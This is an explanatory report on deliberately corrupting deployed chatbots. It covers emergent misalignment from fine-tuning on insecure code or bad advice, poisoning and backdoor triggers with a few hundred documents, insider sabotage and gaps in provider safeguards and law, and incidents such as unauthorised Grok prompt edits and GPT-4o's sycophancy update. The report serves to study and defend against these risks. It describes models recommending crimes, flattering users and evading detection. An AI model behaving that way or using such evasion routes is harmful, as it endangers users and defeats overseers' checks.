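| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
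| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Both Qwen models lost some alignment even after training on secure code, so part of their decline came from the fine-tuning itself. None of the models trained on insecure code had a statistically detectable loss of accuracy on 228 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, although a sample that small could miss a drop of a few points. GPT-4o's moral ratings became more extreme. When Costa and Vicente asked it to play various characters and rate moral statements, it chose one end of the scale in 73 per cent of its answers after training on insecure code, compared with 19 per cent before fine-tuning and 48 per cent after training on secure code.

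An experiment at OpenAI came closer to producing a reversed chatbot. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Both kinds of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned in every field, while correct advice did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

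Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, and the resulting models were less likely to give absurd answers or recommend crimes. That is worrying, because disguised harm requires plausible bad advice. Still, most answers to questions outside the training subject remain acceptable in experiments like these. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 27 per cent of cases after training on bad medical or bad sports advice, and 35 per cent after bad financial advice. Those figures exclude bad advice on the subject each model was trained on.

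Wang and colleagues also deliberately reversed a reward. They trained o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate responses. The model became significantly misaligned in several fields. It also grew less coherent during training, so the researchers had to evaluate versions from before the decline became severe. Some of its written reasoning referred to a "bad boy" persona, which anyone monitoring that reasoning could have spotted. The resulting model was more like a working assistant than the one produced by the GPT-2 accident, but its faults were not limited to inconspicuous factual errors.

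This spread would mostly hinder a saboteur, because developers would need few tests to notice it. If 6 per cent of answers were misaligned, developers who checked 49 randomly chosen answers to similar questions would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

### Why it spreads, and how reliably

The leading explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including villains. Fine-tuning on harmful answers makes the villainous characters more prominent because they would give such answers, and this brings out the rest of their behaviour too. Wang and colleagues looked for this inside GPT-4o by breaking its internal activity into recurring patterns. One pattern, which they call the toxic persona, was strongest on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned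 models behave better.

Later work supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar patterns in four models with public weights (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time by strengthening individual patterns, and they traced the patterns to web documents about villains and domination. Nadaf suppressed a related structure throughout the training of a 14-billion-weight model, and the misalignment rate fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. But this also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so the narrow habit of giving bad advice was hard to separate from the general hostility, at least in that model.

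*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that explanations of this kind rely on complicated and subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal representations. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes models that gave misaligned answers 5.9 per cent of the time after training on harmless data about aesthetic preferences, and 4.5 per cent of the time after training on scatological data. Some models trained on insecure code did so about as often, so a rate of a few per cent is weak evidence that a model has learned malice. Nadaf's own attempt to repeat the original control also failed. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained on the educational version.

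The largest replication, Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), had mixed results. They evaluated more than a million responses and reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. They then trained 12 models with public weights on insecure code, twice each. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times, and both were among the largest models tested. Three others became misaligned once. When asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

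Insecure code may be a weak way to produce the effect. Wang and colleagues point to other research in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent, and their own experiments found that bad advice had a stronger effect than bad code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues also warn, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), that reported rates depend heavily on the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores. They tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. A model that talks about ruling the world poses little threat to a patient, but it may get the same score as one that gives dangerous medical advice.

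Broad misalignment after narrow training occurs in some leading models, but testers cannot rely on it to reveal a narrow fault. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code first and became broadly misaligned later. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping the training earlier would have avoided it while preserving at least 90 per cent of the coding behaviour. Stopping early is therefore a useful precaution for a company that fine-tunes models in good faith. But because a model can have a narrow fault without showing general hostility, testers need to test the subjects where bad advice would do the most damage.

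Emergent misalignment can also be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on insecure code, then retrained it on 120 examples of secure code, which removed almost all of the measured misalignment. The same amount of retraining on correct health advice reduced misalignment to 0.5 per cent, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Ordinary updates might therefore remove the hostility that testers notice before they remove the fault that a saboteur intended. Domingues and colleagues add that some apparent remedies only hide misalignment, so the model passes standard tests but misbehaves in particular contexts.

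These experiments needed modest access. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned the GPT models through OpenAI's API, as a paying customer could. But this changes only the customer's private copy, not the version everyone else uses. To reach the public, an insider, or an intruder with similar access, would have to alter the provider's training or install the corrupted model. Domingues and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues that induced emergent misalignment in production reinforcement learning. That is closer to how providers train their models, but still very different from a corrupted model serving the public.

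### A few hundred documents

An outsider might not need access to the provider if the provider trains on text the outsider can write. Planting harmful material in training data is called poisoning. Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoning needed as a percentage of the training data, which made large models seem safe. For a model that trains on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), poisoning 0.1 per cent would take 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment described next.

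In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred poisoned documents could be enough to corrupt a model's behaviour. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

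The models learned to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared, but otherwise stayed capable and wrote normally. This would annoy users more than it would endanger them. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pre-training. In a second experiment, a trigger made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Giving wrong advice about a whole class of medicines in ordinary conversation is more complicated, and a secret loyalty would be more complicated still. Souly and colleagues leave open whether such behaviour would take more poisoned documents.

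Experiments that poisoned fine-tuning data came somewhat closer to producing harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, learned to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. The poisoned model performed about as well on standard tests as one trained on clean data. The harm still depended on someone making a dangerous request, and the attack required access to the fine-tuning data, which is harder for an outsider to reach than the public web.

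It is unclear how much of this would apply to a current chatbot. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion weights, about a fiftieth as many as DeepSeek-V3.1. The constant number might hold at that scale, but these results don't show whether it does. Providers also filter their data and train their models extensively after pre-training. When Souly and colleagues continued to train the language-switching models on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had introduced it. They did not test whether any of the pre-training backdoors would survive the full process of turning a model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive.

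At least one reported case involves a publicly available model. Banerjee and Aarne write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that later became part of the training data for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. The text gave users a way around the model's safeguards. The case suggests that planted material can get through a real company's training process without an insider's help. But it affected people who used the trick to get answers the model would otherwise have refused, and someone asking an ordinary question about painkillers would have had no reason to trigger it.

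## Published safeguards, security standards and laws

Most of the experiments described so far changed a model that only the researchers used. To reach the public, an altered model or system prompt would have to get through a provider's release process, where colleagues or automatic checks might stop it. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI name many of these barriers in their published policies, though none describes the whole process. The policies describe what the companies intend to do but contain little evidence of how well the barriers work.

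### From an employee's screen to the public

An employee who wanted a chatbot to start recommending ibuprofen to people on warfarin would first need access to something that affects its answers, such as its prompts or training. xAI (2026) states in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* that it grants access by role and gives staff only the permissions they need. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-factor authentication, detailed logs and approval by more than one person among its protections for the weights of unreleased models. Such limits exclude most of a company's staff, but some employees still need to edit prompts and run training.

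That person should then need a colleague's agreement. Anthropic (2026) publishes non-binding plans from October 2024 that call for several people to authorise access to the weights and for mandatory review of production code, the software that runs the live service. In May 2025 it listed two-party authorisation and formal procedures for managing changes among its security measures.

Review works best on a system prompt, because a colleague can read it, but only if nobody can skip the review. xAI said someone skipped it for a change to Grok's prompt in May 2025. When the weights are changed, a reviewer can read only the training software and some of the training data, and may miss the bad examples. If 250 of 100,000 training examples were bad, a reviewer who read 200 at random would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing none of them.

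Automatic filters can search all of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne start from the finding that 250 poisoned documents can corrupt a model. They calculate that if a filter removed 99.9 per cent of such documents, an attacker would need to plant 1,000 times as many, which is 250,000 documents or about 287 million tokens. They emphasise that this is only 0.00029 per cent of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. Still, planting that many documents would be much more work for an outsider than planting 250. Insiders may find it easier, because they may know how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably check the private data used in later training less strictly than text from the web, which would help an insider.

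Once the company has approved a model, it can make sure that no other model replaces it. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one weight would almost certainly change the code. The company can also add a digital signature to record its approval, and set its servers to load only that version. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that providers keep comparing the model in service with the approved one, and that someone independent confirm the match before release. Companies could sign system prompts in the same way.

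A valid signature shows only that the company approved the model. If the employee corrupted the training data early enough, the company would sign the corrupted model. Checksums are also of little use during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Making training exactly repeatable might help, because an auditor could then run it again and compare the results. Banerjee and Aarne say this needs more research.

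Tests before release could catch what the reviewers missed, but only if the tests cover the right subject. OpenAI's framework focuses on whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, or could escape human control. A model could pass all of these tests and still give dangerous advice about painkillers. Smaller updates may also get less testing. xAI promises a full assessment at least once a year and says it may run smaller ones when it releases an updated model. Neither company lists a new system prompt as a reason to test again.

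In a staged release, the provider gives a change to a small share of users and extends it to more if nothing goes wrong. This works well for faults that quickly cause crashes or many complaints, but much less well for delayed harm. If a service with 700 million weekly users gave an altered model to 1 per cent of them, 7 million people would receive it. At one extra death per million users, about seven would die, scattered among people who were already at risk of bleeding. The provider would probably see nothing unusual and release the model to everyone else.

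After release, companies rely on monitoring. xAI lists automatic alerts, user feedback and public posts on X, while OpenAI also expects to learn of incidents from employees, regulators and the press. Most of these channels depend on somebody recognising a bad answer. Anthropic is developing a different kind of check. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, describes a prototype that runs on the live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic, which revealed one rare, harmless fault. The prototype could detect a substituted model, but it would not detect corruption in the approved model.

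The last barrier is rolling back to a clean earlier version. That version may not exist if the corruption entered at the start of training and the company has built several releases on the same base.

| Barrier | Change to a system prompt | Change to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Restrict who can edit the text | Restrict who can reach the weights, data and training software |
| Review by a colleague | Covers the whole change | Covers code and data, but not the weights themselves |
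| Data filters | Do not apply | Apply before training |
| Checksum and signature | Confirm that the approved text is in use | Confirm that the approved model is in use |
| Tests before release | Possible, but an urgent edit leaves little time | Companies test major versions |
| Staged release | Possible | Possible |
| Rollback | Restores the old text | Took OpenAI about 24 hours in April 2025 |

Being able to change prompts quickly helped OpenAI in April 2025. An emergency route for such changes is useful only if it skips some of the usual delays, but a saboteur could use the same route.

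### What the providers promise about insiders

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the most ambitious recommendation. It says that by the time AI could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not do much more to cause a catastrophe. The argument should allow for unauthorised changes to models, and the controls should bind everyone up to the chief executive. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

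By January 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all critical development work, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. However, it has stopped routinely checking a sample of its later training data and rewards for conflicts with its published principles for Claude, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a sensible reason to drop a check meant to catch mistakes, but a weaker reason to drop one meant to deter sabotage, since a check can deter people without ever finding anything.

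OpenAI screens and trains employees and contractors, and watches for unusual activity on its internal systems. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how these measures would apply to executives. xAI includes insiders among the attackers its security must withstand, and describes role-based access, encrypted weights and real-time monitoring against unauthorised transfer. It also lists system prompts as a safeguard, because they can include instructions to refuse dangerous requests. Surprisingly, it doesn't say who reviews changes to these prompts, even though xAI's best-known tampering incident involved one.

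The security recommendations in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, mainly concern the theft of model weights. This emphasis is common. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, compares twelve companies' policies and describes their shared approach to securing weights as keeping out unauthorised people. That approach does not by itself address an authorised employee with bad intentions.

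The policies' definitions of harm also fit this scenario badly. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, so several hundred deaths would fall far short. OpenAI's threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but OpenAI applies it to four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Manipulation comes closest to disguised bad advice, but OpenAI's examples are influence campaigns and election interference, and it calls its approach to this category exploratory.

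Outside assessments help somewhat in comparing providers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. A provider can score well and still have poor security, and neither assessment tested whether an altered model could get past a provider's controls.

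An incident at Anthropic offers rare evidence of how safeguards perform in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use the company's models for work outside their assignments, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning that Mythos Preview was exposed. This did little to shorten the episode, because the route had been open for several weeks before an outside tip alerted the company. The contractors did not take any weights or reach the core network, so this was misuse rather than tampering.

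### Why protection against theft is not enough

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposes five security levels, each corresponding to a stronger attacker. Companies often use these levels to describe their security.

| RAND security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
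| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Anthropic recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. However, RAND designed its levels to keep model weights secret, rather than to protect their integrity by preventing unauthorised changes. Anthropic limits how much data can leave its network, which makes theft harder because a thief has to copy out an enormous file. The limit doesn't stop an employee from corrupting the training data, because that doesn't require moving any data out of the network.

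Theft and alteration of a model also differ in how many people they involve. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard it was then applying to its most capable models. It reasoned that the threats it was considering required many people to have unguarded access to a model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one added little to the risk. That argument may be fair for theft, but it doesn't apply to alteration, because one employee who changed the official model could reach every user.

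Rules designed to prevent theft can even leave out models that could do serious damage if altered. METR's (2025) sample framework for companies includes encrypted weights, limits on unmonitored internal access and protection against insiders, but it exempts any model less capable than one that is already free to download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could get a better model for free. But a cheap, older model may answer millions of health questions a day, and altering it could do as much damage as altering the newest one.

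Many measures help with both problems, including access limits, two-person approval and good logs. How much they help depends on the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne rank states above insiders as a threat because states have money, strategic motives and a record of sabotaging industrial systems, although the risk of retaliation restrains them. Insiders have better access, but the threat of prosecution deters some of them. Terrorist groups would probably have to rely on crude methods such as planting bad text in public data.

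The same study ranks corrupted training data first among methods of attack. It considers direct damage to the weights a lesser threat because developers can detect it. Zeroed weights are visible in the file, and added noise lowers performance. A substituted model may show neither sign, since an attacker can train it elsewhere until it performs normally on standard tests, then install it in place of the real one. Comparing checksums is a fairly simple way to expose the substitution, so the danger is greatest where nobody compares them or where the person who installs models can also sign them.

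### What the law requires

No major AI law mentions deliberate reversal. The closest ones require companies to plan for severe risks and report serious incidents, while older computer-crime laws punish individuals.

| Law | Who must comply | What it requires | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
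| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
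| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Anyone | Do not intentionally damage a computer without authorisation | 10 years in prison for a first offence, or life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes death |

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Its safety chapter gives a company ten days to make a first report after learning that its model was involved in a death. The code's security commitment refers to unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft, so it covers intruders better than it covers employees who misuse legitimate access.

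SB 53 comes closer to covering the scenario. It requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, by insiders as well as outsiders. These developers must also report any unauthorised change to a model's weights that results in death or injury, normally within 15 days. This would cover an employee who secretly retrained a model to give deadly advice. It would not clearly cover a malicious system prompt, which does not change the weights, or a change that the chief executive had authorised. A company can also report a death only if it knows that the change caused it. The maximum fine is small for such companies, at 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for the main rules.

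New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its amended version largely follows the California law. Anthropic (2026) has proposed stronger rules that would require developers to show how they had reduced a defined set of catastrophic risks and to answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results.

The prospect of prison probably deters an individual saboteur more than any fine on the company would. Banerjee and Aarne note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but to their knowledge no court has applied that law to an employee who corrupts a model through legitimate access.

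In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are allowed to see information do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for an improper purpose. That helps an insider accused of improper access, but intentional damage is a separate offence. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who had sabotaged his employer's systems, even though his job gave him broad access to them. Prosecutors could argue that retraining a chatbot to give harmful advice also damages a computer system, though a defendant might reply that changing models was their job.

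The British Computer Misuse Act allows a life sentence for unauthorised acts on a computer that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare. Whether an act is unauthorised depends on who is entitled to permit it, so the law is easier to apply to a junior employee than to an owner.

### When the owner or a government gives the order

An owner who wants to reverse the system's outputs can approve the change, sign the new model and tell the security team to ignore the alert. The company's internal safeguards exist to enforce its decisions, so they offer little protection against a malicious one. Homicide and fraud laws still apply to an owner, but they usually take effect after the harm.

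*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) treats the people who supervise an AI system as a possible target of attack. The study, led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, discusses bribery, coercion and disgruntled staff, and includes instructions from superiors in its map of how supervision works. Effective supervisors need to understand the system, be able to intervene, control their own actions and have the right intentions. A threat of dismissal could undermine their control over their own actions, and an owner could remove their ability to intervene by withdrawing their access.

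An engineer who is plainly ordered to make medical advice dangerous can still refuse, and has every reason to do so and to tell others. However, the owner could hide the purpose by dividing the work so that one person edits the data, another runs the training and nobody sees the whole plan. Banerjee and Aarne recommend some division of this kind to protect data filters from insiders, but acknowledge that it concentrates power among the few people who know how everything fits together. Limiting what junior staff can do may therefore make it easier for an executive to carry out such a plan. Some changes also need little cooperation, since one person may be able to edit a system prompt alone.

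Someone who won't cooperate may also report the order. Anthropic's policy allows anonymous reports, promises protection from retaliation and requires quarterly updates to the board. At least one board member must receive any report about the officer in charge of the policy, but the policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. But its definition of catastrophic risk is narrow and excludes lawful federal government activity. A government could also classify the order as secret, so that an employee who revealed it would face prosecution.

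Outside testers can question a public chatbot without the owner's approval. They may find a broad change quickly but could miss one aimed at users in another country. Closer access requires the company's cooperation. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators who will see more of its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually do. For now, its formal reviews mostly examine the company's own risk reports, which a dishonest executive might falsify.

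Comparing answers from different companies' models could expose a change at a single provider, whoever ordered it, because competitors are harder for one owner to control. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI from several developers for this purpose. Comparison would work less well if a government gave the same order to every company in its territory, but users could still check the answers against foreign models or models they had downloaded earlier.

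### The disagreement over feasibility

Researchers disagree about whether these measures would prevent tampering. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that its feasibility in practice "has not been established", but they report that experimenters have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. Some researchers expect that more capable models will carry out more sophisticated hidden behaviour and that attackers will find ways to make it hard to detect. Others think security measures will be enough to prevent tampering.

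The passage defines tampering as interference with a system's development, which leaves out some easier changes, such as rewriting a system prompt. The Grok incident showed that one person could do that to a chatbot in public use. The dispute is about lasting, well-hidden changes to the weights. Optimists can cite checksums, two-person approval and the lack of any known case of mass harm, but pessimists can reply that a successful hidden change would not be among the known cases. Banerjee and Aarne describe all the main defences, including security, data checks, model audits and monitoring in use, as significantly underdeveloped.

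Banerjee and Aarne propose realistic tests, led by the government, in which American intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' systems and private security firms try to poison leading models. The results could settle part of the argument by showing how many attempts succeeded and how long companies took to find each one, figures that published policies don't include.

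## Incidents in which a public chatbot changed for everyone at once

The best evidence on how long providers take to find a bad change comes from real incidents, since no one has yet run the realistic attacks that Banerjee and Aarne propose. Several companies have made a popular chatbot worse and later explained what happened. Most of these changes were mistakes by people who had permission to make them, but two edits to Grok's system prompt, in February and May 2025, appear to have broken xAI's rules.

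### The edit to Grok in May 2025

Grok answers questions publicly on X, the social network that xAI owns, when a user tags it in a post. According to a statement from xAI, which VentureBeat reproduces in full, someone edited the system prompt for these replies at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025 so that Grok would give a particular response on a political topic. The company said the change had circumvented its review process for prompts, but it did not explain how, name the person or describe the edit in detail.

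Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about HBO's changes of name or a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Sometimes it answered the question first. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a reply that gave a baseball player's statistics and then moved on to white farmers. When users objected, Grok apologised and then brought up South Africa again. The replies were coherent, and some cited figures on farm murders, so many might have passed unnoticed in a conversation about South Africa. People noticed the edit because it also affected unrelated questions, such as the one about baseball.

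New York Times reporter Aric Toler documented the behaviour the same day. It lasted "several hours", according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, though xAI's statement gives no end time. Many of the replies were then deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and published its explanation late on Thursday, long after the replies had stopped.

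Nobody outside xAI knows who made the edit. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports that, the day before, Musk had shared a post about murdered white farmers and Grok had contradicted it. Gizmodo suspects Musk but says it has no proof, and adds that employees might have acted to please him. It matters who made the edit because stricter review might stop an employee but not an owner.

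It is also unclear how many people saw the replies. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X between March and May 2025, a period that includes the incident. Grok's replies typically reached small audiences. Only 8.7 per cent of the exchanges concerned health, compared with 38 per cent for politics. But the sample leaves out exchanges in which either post had disappeared, so it cannot be used to count the deleted replies.

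xAI promised three changes. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automatic systems missed.

### The February edit and the July update

The May edit was the second of its kind in three months. In February, Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users discovered it by asking Grok to display its reasoning (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who "thought it would help" and said the company had reversed the change once users pointed it out. He also said Musk was not involved.

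This edit was much closer to a covert, selective change, because it affected one narrow subject and the answers could look normal. xAI has not given a start date, so nobody can say how long the edit would have lasted if Grok's reasoning had been hidden. Removing it may not have fully solved the problem. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in April Grok still gave softened answers about Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI was steering the model another way, such as through further training, but the tests do not establish the cause.

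In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost any conversation. The company had found the patterns inside the model that represented the bridge and strengthened them. The system prompt would have shown no sign of this change, which limits how much outsiders can learn from published prompts.

Changes that xAI itself made caused the July 2025 incident. Over the weekend after 4 July, the company told Grok to treat subjective views from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that by 8 July Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". Grok also identified a woman in a screenshot as the holder of an X account that appears to have had no connection with her. Turkey blocked some access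 to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day, but its later explanation concerned other instructions. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally brought back old instructions. One told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it answered hateful posts with more hate. The update was live for 16 hours, which puts the end at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. Both sets of instructions may have contributed.

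The episode was also an early test of the safeguards xAI had promised in May. Publishing the prompts helped a little, since The Verge reported the new "politically incorrect" instruction on 7 July, before the worst posts. But outsiders cannot remove a bad instruction, and internal review does not stop a change the company wants. xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July, yet Grok kept posting until the afternoon.

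Editing the prompt again did not fully fix the problem. Musk wrote on 12 July that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok's behaviour through the system prompt, and he blamed "garbage" in the underlying model (post reproduced in Maginative, 2025). A provider can restore an old prompt quickly, but writing a new one that produces the intended behaviour may take much longer.

### An update that users liked

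OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was less obviously bad. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) reports that it also supported delusions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI thinks several training changes combined to cause this, although each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

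The automated test results were generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI went with the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

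OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April without announcing it, because it expected the change to be subtle. It watched usage and feedback for two days, then edited the system prompt on Sunday night. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours, partly to keep the service stable, so most users had the new model for about four days.

This is a worrying precedent for disguised harm. A staged release can stop a harmful change only if the provider measures something that reveals the harm, and users' approval is a poor measure of advice that pleases people while hurting them. A model that recommended the wrong painkiller in a warm, confident tone might do well in the same trial. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good, which gives more weight to testers' doubts. It also promised to test for flattery, but those tests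 would not detect a swapped drug name.

### Faults that took weeks to explain

The faults in Claude in August 2025 lasted much longer. Users began to complain early in the month, around the time the routing fault started, but Anthropic did not investigate until late August. Two more faults began around then. One inserted stray characters into answers. The other came from a compiler (software that translates code into instructions for a particular chip) and sometimes made the model discard the most likely next word.

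On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic divided work among its servers made the routing fault worse. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages then tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. Users' reports seemed to conflict, and the company did not immediately connect the jump in complaints with the change.

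Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not reported. Those rules protect users, but they would also make it harder to catch a saboteur by having experts read a random sample of live answers. Anthropic has promised to test quality continuously on the live service, which could help without exposing private conversations.

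Anthropic deployed its fix for the routing fault 30 days after the fault began. Its *Model output quality* (2025), a page of notices to customers, records that the company described the problem publicly on 9 September and declared the incident resolved on 17 September. At that point the company was still installing the routing fix on Amazon's service.

Similar complaints about Claude Code returned in the spring of 2026. Anthropic traced them to three changes: the lower reasoning setting, the instruction to keep answers short, and a fault introduced on 26 March. To save time, the tool was supposed to delete its old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every later step, so it no longer had a record of why it had done things.

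This faulty change had passed several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the fault hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. AI reviewers may therefore shorten such delays, although a single bug is weak evidence.

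Customers had produced detailed evidence before Anthropic explained anything. In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Nolan (2026) describes an analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD. According to the analysis, Claude Code had since late February been reading less of a program before editing it. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analysis was probably based partly on a misreading of the data. The analysis and his reply may both have been partly right, because the reported decline starts before the first of the three changes Anthropic later identified.

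Anthropic has since built tools that make edits to Claude Code's system prompt easier to review and audit, and it says it will run a broad set of tests on every edit. Changes that might make the model less capable will also get a trial period and a gradual release. These measures should help against sabotage as well as mistakes, as long as a saboteur cannot bypass them.

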